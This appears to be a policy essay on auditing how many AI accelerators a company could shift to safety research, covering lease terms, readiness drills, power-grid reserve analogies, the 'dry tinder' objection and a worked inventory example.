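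The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports a May post in which Elon Musk described the terms slightly differently, as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side "thereafter". Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so the two accounts agree if Musk's figure includes the notice. If notice could start only after day 180, Anthropic would have had the machines for at least 270 days. The filing is the better source, but the contract would be needed to confirm the terms.

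The dates have since changed. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that, under the terms in Anthropic's filing, the initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' written notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could end as early as about late April and late June. By mid-November, no one had reported a cancellation notice. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, which circulated on X that month, suggested the deal wouldn't last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

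A more unusual claim is that SpaceX can take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. *Anthropic's compute week*, in the newsletter sensemaker, attributes this to a post by Musk and treats it as a term of the contract, apparently with SpaceX as the only judge. The passage on the agreements in SpaceX's June filing contains no such condition. It could still be in the contract, which isn't public, but an inventory should list it as unconfirmed. After the initial periods, either side can end the agreements without giving a reason, so a harm clause would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act sooner.

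Anthropic could therefore list these machines for a two-month safety project, but not for one that needs them throughout 2027. Musk promised "a reasonable off-ramp" but also said SpaceX might need the machines if compute became very scarce. Machines that Anthropic had moved to safety work could then be used to train SpaceX's next Grok model.

Other contracts are harder to end. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can end its Google and Amazon agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Either side can cancel about $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time. An inventory should therefore list the conditions for ending each contract, since a "yes" or "no" would hide these differences.

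### Keeping the list current and testing it

An accurate inventory can become badly wrong as it ages. If 2% of the listed machines take on a new job or commitment each day, only about 55% of the entries will still be right after a month. The company's scheduler should update the entries for current use at least once a day. Contracts change less often, but staff should enter a new lease or customer promise before it takes effect. A full review every quarter would catch errors in fields that nobody has reason to check daily, such as security and authority.

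The notice period should be the length of the slowest sequence of steps. Suppose approval takes a day, the supplier then needs five days to approve the new use, and installing software and testing take two days after that. The notice period is eight days. Saving the current job also takes a day, but it doesn't lengthen the notice period because it can be done while the company waits for the supplier.

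A drill tests whether the listed machines can be moved to safety work by moving some of them. The auditor draws a random sample from the inventory without warning, and someone with authority orders the move. The safety team then tries to run a prepared job on each machine. At the deadline, the auditor counts the machines doing useful work. A machine that is free but has the wrong software counts as a failure.

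Suppose a company lists 10,000 accelerators that it could move to safety work on seven days' notice, and in a drill, 240 of a sample of 300 are ready in time. The auditor should count about 8,000 as movable, give or take 450. The company can raise the figure by fixing the problems and passing another drill.

A scattered sample is good for finding bad entries but doesn't show whether the company can move thousands of machines at once. The network may be able to supply data to 300 machines but not 10,000, and installing the software may depend on three engineers who can't work around the clock. An occasional drill should therefore move a whole block of machines. Moving 1,000 accelerators for three days takes 72,000 accelerator-hours, or $144,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour, plus the cost of the interrupted work. At least some drills should happen when customer demand is high, since a company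 can free machines much more easily over a holiday.

### How electricity grids keep reserves

Grid operators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A large power station can fail without warning, and other sources have to make up the loss within minutes. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, buys some reserves that must be available within 10 minutes and others within 30.

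A power plant can sell as reserve only the output it can add by the deadline. A 500-megawatt plant producing 400 megawatts has 100 to spare, but if its output can rise by only five megawatts a minute, it can offer just 50 megawatts of 10-minute reserve. Similarly, "30,000 movable accelerators" means little unless the company states how much notice it needs to move them.

PJM also chooses energy and reserves together, so that it doesn't buy the same megawatt for both. To sell capacity to PJM, a plant outside its area must provide a "letter of non-recallability" confirming that no other grid can call the capacity back. Compute suppliers could write similar letters, giving up their right to take capacity back for as long as the safety promise lasts. On the published terms, SpaceX's machines wouldn't qualify for a one-year promise without such a letter.

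Grid operators check plants' claims about how much power they can supply. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, measures how much a plant that is switched off can produce within 10 or 30 minutes, then adjusts the figure for how the plant performs when called on. After PJM, another grid operator, changed its reserve market in late 2022, plants repeatedly delivered much less than they had promised. In May 2023 PJM raised its requirement for the fastest reserves by 30% to compensate. A plant that falls short may also have to repay money it earned earlier for standing by.

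The comparison has two weaknesses. Megawatts on the grid are largely interchangeable, whereas a safety team may need a particular chip with a particular network. PJM also calls on its reserves several times in a typical year, so it regularly sees how they perform. A company might not move compute in a real emergency until the stakes are already high, which makes drills even more important for companies than for PJM.

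The grid operator PJM pays power plants to stand by, but an AI company may get nothing for listing its machines, so it may have little reason to keep the list accurate. A regulator could pay for drills, or count capacity towards a legal requirement only if it has passed a drill.

### The dry tinder objection

Capacity that can move quickly to safety research can usually move back just as quickly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection on a much larger scale, comparing AI Futures Project's Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

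Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing. Forethought calculates that the stock would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, countries could use those chips for a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.

AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes this cycle about five times faster. A 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times. Progress that would otherwise take a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies could also start using all the dangerous algorithms that researchers had published during the pause but that the agreement had kept them from using.

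Forethought says how much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If a rapid cycle was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make the outcome worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented the cycle, building so many chips could create a new danger.

The same thing could happen inside one company. Under the proposed split of 70% for customers, 25% for safety and 5% for development, moving the safety machines to development would give it six times as much compute. The company's research might then go about 3.5 times faster, based on AI Futures Project's estimate, though applying that estimate to a single company is a stretch. If the company moved the customers' machines too, development would have 20 times its original compute and might go about eight times faster. Most of the capacity that could be moved to development is therefore in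 the machines that serve customers, and it would still be there if the safety programme were smaller.

The company might also get more out of the same machines after a pause than before it. AI Futures Project worries that companies would generate training data before a pause to use afterwards, and notes that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

The best reply is that reassigning existing machines doesn't add any compute, while Forethought's frightening figures come from building more chips. Forethought prefers to stop expanding hardware and advance software slowly first, because countries can add chips later far more easily than they can agree to destroy them. The risk is that this might require less transparent AI designs sooner, whereas more compute could let companies run large models whose reasoning people can read. But neither approach is a reason to leave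 existing machines in capability research.

The objection is much stronger against a company that buys extra accelerators and leaves them idle as a "safety reserve". These machines add to the total but produce no safety research while idle. A company should normally use them for safety work or not buy them.

The rules can also make it harder to move machines back to development. They could require an auditor to approve each return and the company to announce it 30 days ahead. A company could ignore both requirements, but the scheduler's logs would then show development jobs on machines listed for safety work. AI Futures Project's publication rule might also deter companies.

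For now, an auditor who notices a breach within a few days is probably fast enough. If AI research became 25 times faster, a one-day delay would allow about as much progress as 25 days do now. Forethought makes the same point about states, and warns that AI systems might help a cheater find weaknesses in the verification equipment.

Under Plan A, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could do the same. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep working. Forethought doubts that either side could detect a breach and destroy the machines before the other side copied its models elsewhere. It doubts even more that leaders would order the attack, since they would expect to lose their own data centres, chip factories and much of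 the new robot industry in return.

Those doubts seem reasonable, but a government that supervises a domestic company can fine it, prosecute its managers or order the building's operator to cut the power, without bombing anything. Another option is to give the hours to an outside nonprofit, as AI Futures Project's scheme allows, so the company can't get them back just by changing a setting. This works less well if the nonprofit needs the company's most sensitive models, which would then be at greater risk of theft.

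### 30,000 machines and two promises

The hypothetical Example Lab has 210,000 accelerators and claims that 30,000 of them are dedicated to safety. The auditor starts with the other 180,000 and asks which could begin safety work within seven days.

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Not claimed for safety | 180,000 |
| Serving customers | −90,000 |
| Restricted by lease | −20,000 |
| In runs that can't stop in time | −25,000 |
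| Unsuitable for the planned safety work | −15,000 |
| Movable within seven days | 30,000 |

The auditor subtracts each machine only once, in the first row that applies. If a rented machine serves customers and its lease also forbids safety tests, it belongs in the customer row.

The fictional lab has promised a regulator that it will move 20,000 accelerators to safety work if one of its models crosses a danger threshold. It has separately promised a group of rival companies that it will move another 20,000. Each recipient could look at the inventory, see 30,000 machines, and conclude that the lab has enough. But one dangerous model would probably trigger both promises, which together require 40,000 machines, 10,000 more than the lab has.

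The inventory should assign each machine to at most one promise at a time, just as the ledger assigns each hour to one claimant. The invented lab can keep the first promise in full and reduce the second to 10,000 machines, or ask the recipients to agree that the same 20,000 machines satisfy both. If it used all 30,000 machines for safety, the share the auditor could support would rise from 11.4% to 25.7% (54,000 of 210,000), provided the moved machines did safety work.

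The auditor should look hardest at the 25,000 machines in runs that can't stop. Most training programs save their progress regularly, so "can't stop" often means the company doesn't want the delay. The hypothetical lab has set up these runs so that they can resume only from the end of a stage, and the current stage has three weeks left. If the lab changed the software to resume from a copy saved each day, all 25,000 could be on the list, and it would have enough machines for both promises.
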